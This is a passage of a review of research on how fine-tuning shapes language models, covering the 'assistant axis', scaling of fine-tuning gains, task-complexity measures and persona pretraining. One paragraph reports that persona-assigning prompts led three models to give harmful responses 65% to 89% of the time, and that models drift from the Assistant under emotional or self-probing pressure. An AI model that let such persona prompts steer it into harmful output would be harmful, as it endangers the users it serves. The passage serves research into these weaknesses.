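In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the Assistant sits among the other characters a model can play. They had three instruction-tuned models answer the same questions as 275 different characters and averaged the models' internal activity for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the model's activity in its normal role, which gave a direction they call the assistant axis. Consultants, reviewers and tutors lie towards the Assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and bards lie towards the other.

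To test whether this direction exists before fine-tuning, the team added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while they completed openings such as "My job is to". The models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often described a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", they more often chose words like "friendly" and "helpful".

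Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the training text, and that fine-tuning later adds other associations, such as being an AI. This suggests that the base model already has many helpful characters to draw on, so a prompt doesn't have to create one.

The test shows that base models respond meaningfully to the direction, but not that it is as prominent in them as in fine-tuned models, because the researchers took the axis from fine-tuned models. The team also mapped the characters in Gemma's base model and found nearly the same main dimensions as in the chat version, but in that comparison the base model read responses written by the chat model, as in the token analysis by Lin and colleagues.

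Fine-tuning makes the Assistant the default character, but models can still depart from it. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Prompts that assigned a suitable persona got the three models to give harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona. Prompted base models can also change character as a conversation goes on.

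### Skills that keep improving

The opposing case begins with tasks that have right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. If fine-tuning only taught a style, scores should have stopped rising early. Instead, they followed a power law:

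P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. With a made-up value of b = 5, doubling the number of examples would raise the score by about 15%, however many the model had already seen.

The team then sorted the mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands.

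They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version only 0.24%. The original case for the hypothesis rested largely on preferences of this kind, which can evidently favour style over correctness.

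A further experiment tested whether fine-tuning helps a model use new information in its prompt. The researchers collected 100 news events that happened after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training text ends. They wrote questions that required an extra step, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023.

When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of these questions correctly. A version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71% correctly, and one fine-tuned on LIMA's data answered 48%. Learning to respond like an assistant therefore explains some of the improvement, but practice at this kind of reasoning seems to have added more.

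None of this proves that the skills were new, because fine-tuning could be making the base model's rare successes routine. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier studies of tokens suggested.

### How much information does fine-tuning add?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. They propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

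C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, all compressed, so the measure puts prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would be very complex without the model need only a short program with it.

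The base models the team tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K on their own. A program of only 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were prompts, including versions of URIAL, and the team describes the gains from these as modest. Higher scores required longer programs, which trained the model on examples or stored changes to its weights.

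Pre-training made high scores possible. The best score that any program achieved with Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% when the weights were random and 67.6% after pre-training. But reaching the best score could take up to about 6 gigabytes of information for SmolLM3, a smaller base model. After fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores further.

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that pre-training supplies most of what the model needs, but a prompt of a few hundred words may not contain enough information to bring all of it out, and fine-tuning adds the rest. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after its developers fine-tuned it, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only brings out existing ability. However, the developers' fine-tuning data included GSM8K's training problems. The program lengths are also only upper limits, since nobody can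 prove that there is no shorter program, such as a better prompt.

### What a prompt cannot reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to describe the limit. They distinguish between making a behaviour more frequent and making it possible in practice. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its base version mostly does the first, because it multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward:

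q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the base model's probability for response y, R(y) is the reward, and a larger β keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the base model. A high enough reward can make a rare response common, but not one that the base model practically never produces. Training can get past this limit if it uses responses from another source, such as a stronger model. Li and Liu argue for this rather than showing it experimentally, and they give no single way to measure which behaviours training can produce.

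Prompts have a similar limit. In the invented persona calculation, the three demonstrations would raise a persona's probability from one in a billion to only one in a million.

A prompt can still contain things that the training text did not. GPT-4 got much better at adding in base 9 when its prompt included sixteen worked sums, and Gemini reasoned about invented animals using statements in its prompt. But how the model uses this material depends on skills it already has.

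A base model may lack examples of the character wanted in an assistant. Marks and colleagues list traits they would like an AI to have but that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. A prompt can describe these traits, but the base model's training text contains few characters who have them. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories and descriptions of such an AI to that text.

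Adding relevant text to pre-training may not be enough by itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained from the start on text meant to give an assistant persona certain values. At the end of pre-training, one such model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary base model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning. But the base models received the questions as plain text, and a prompt that introduced the assistant might have brought out some of the difference before fine-tuning.
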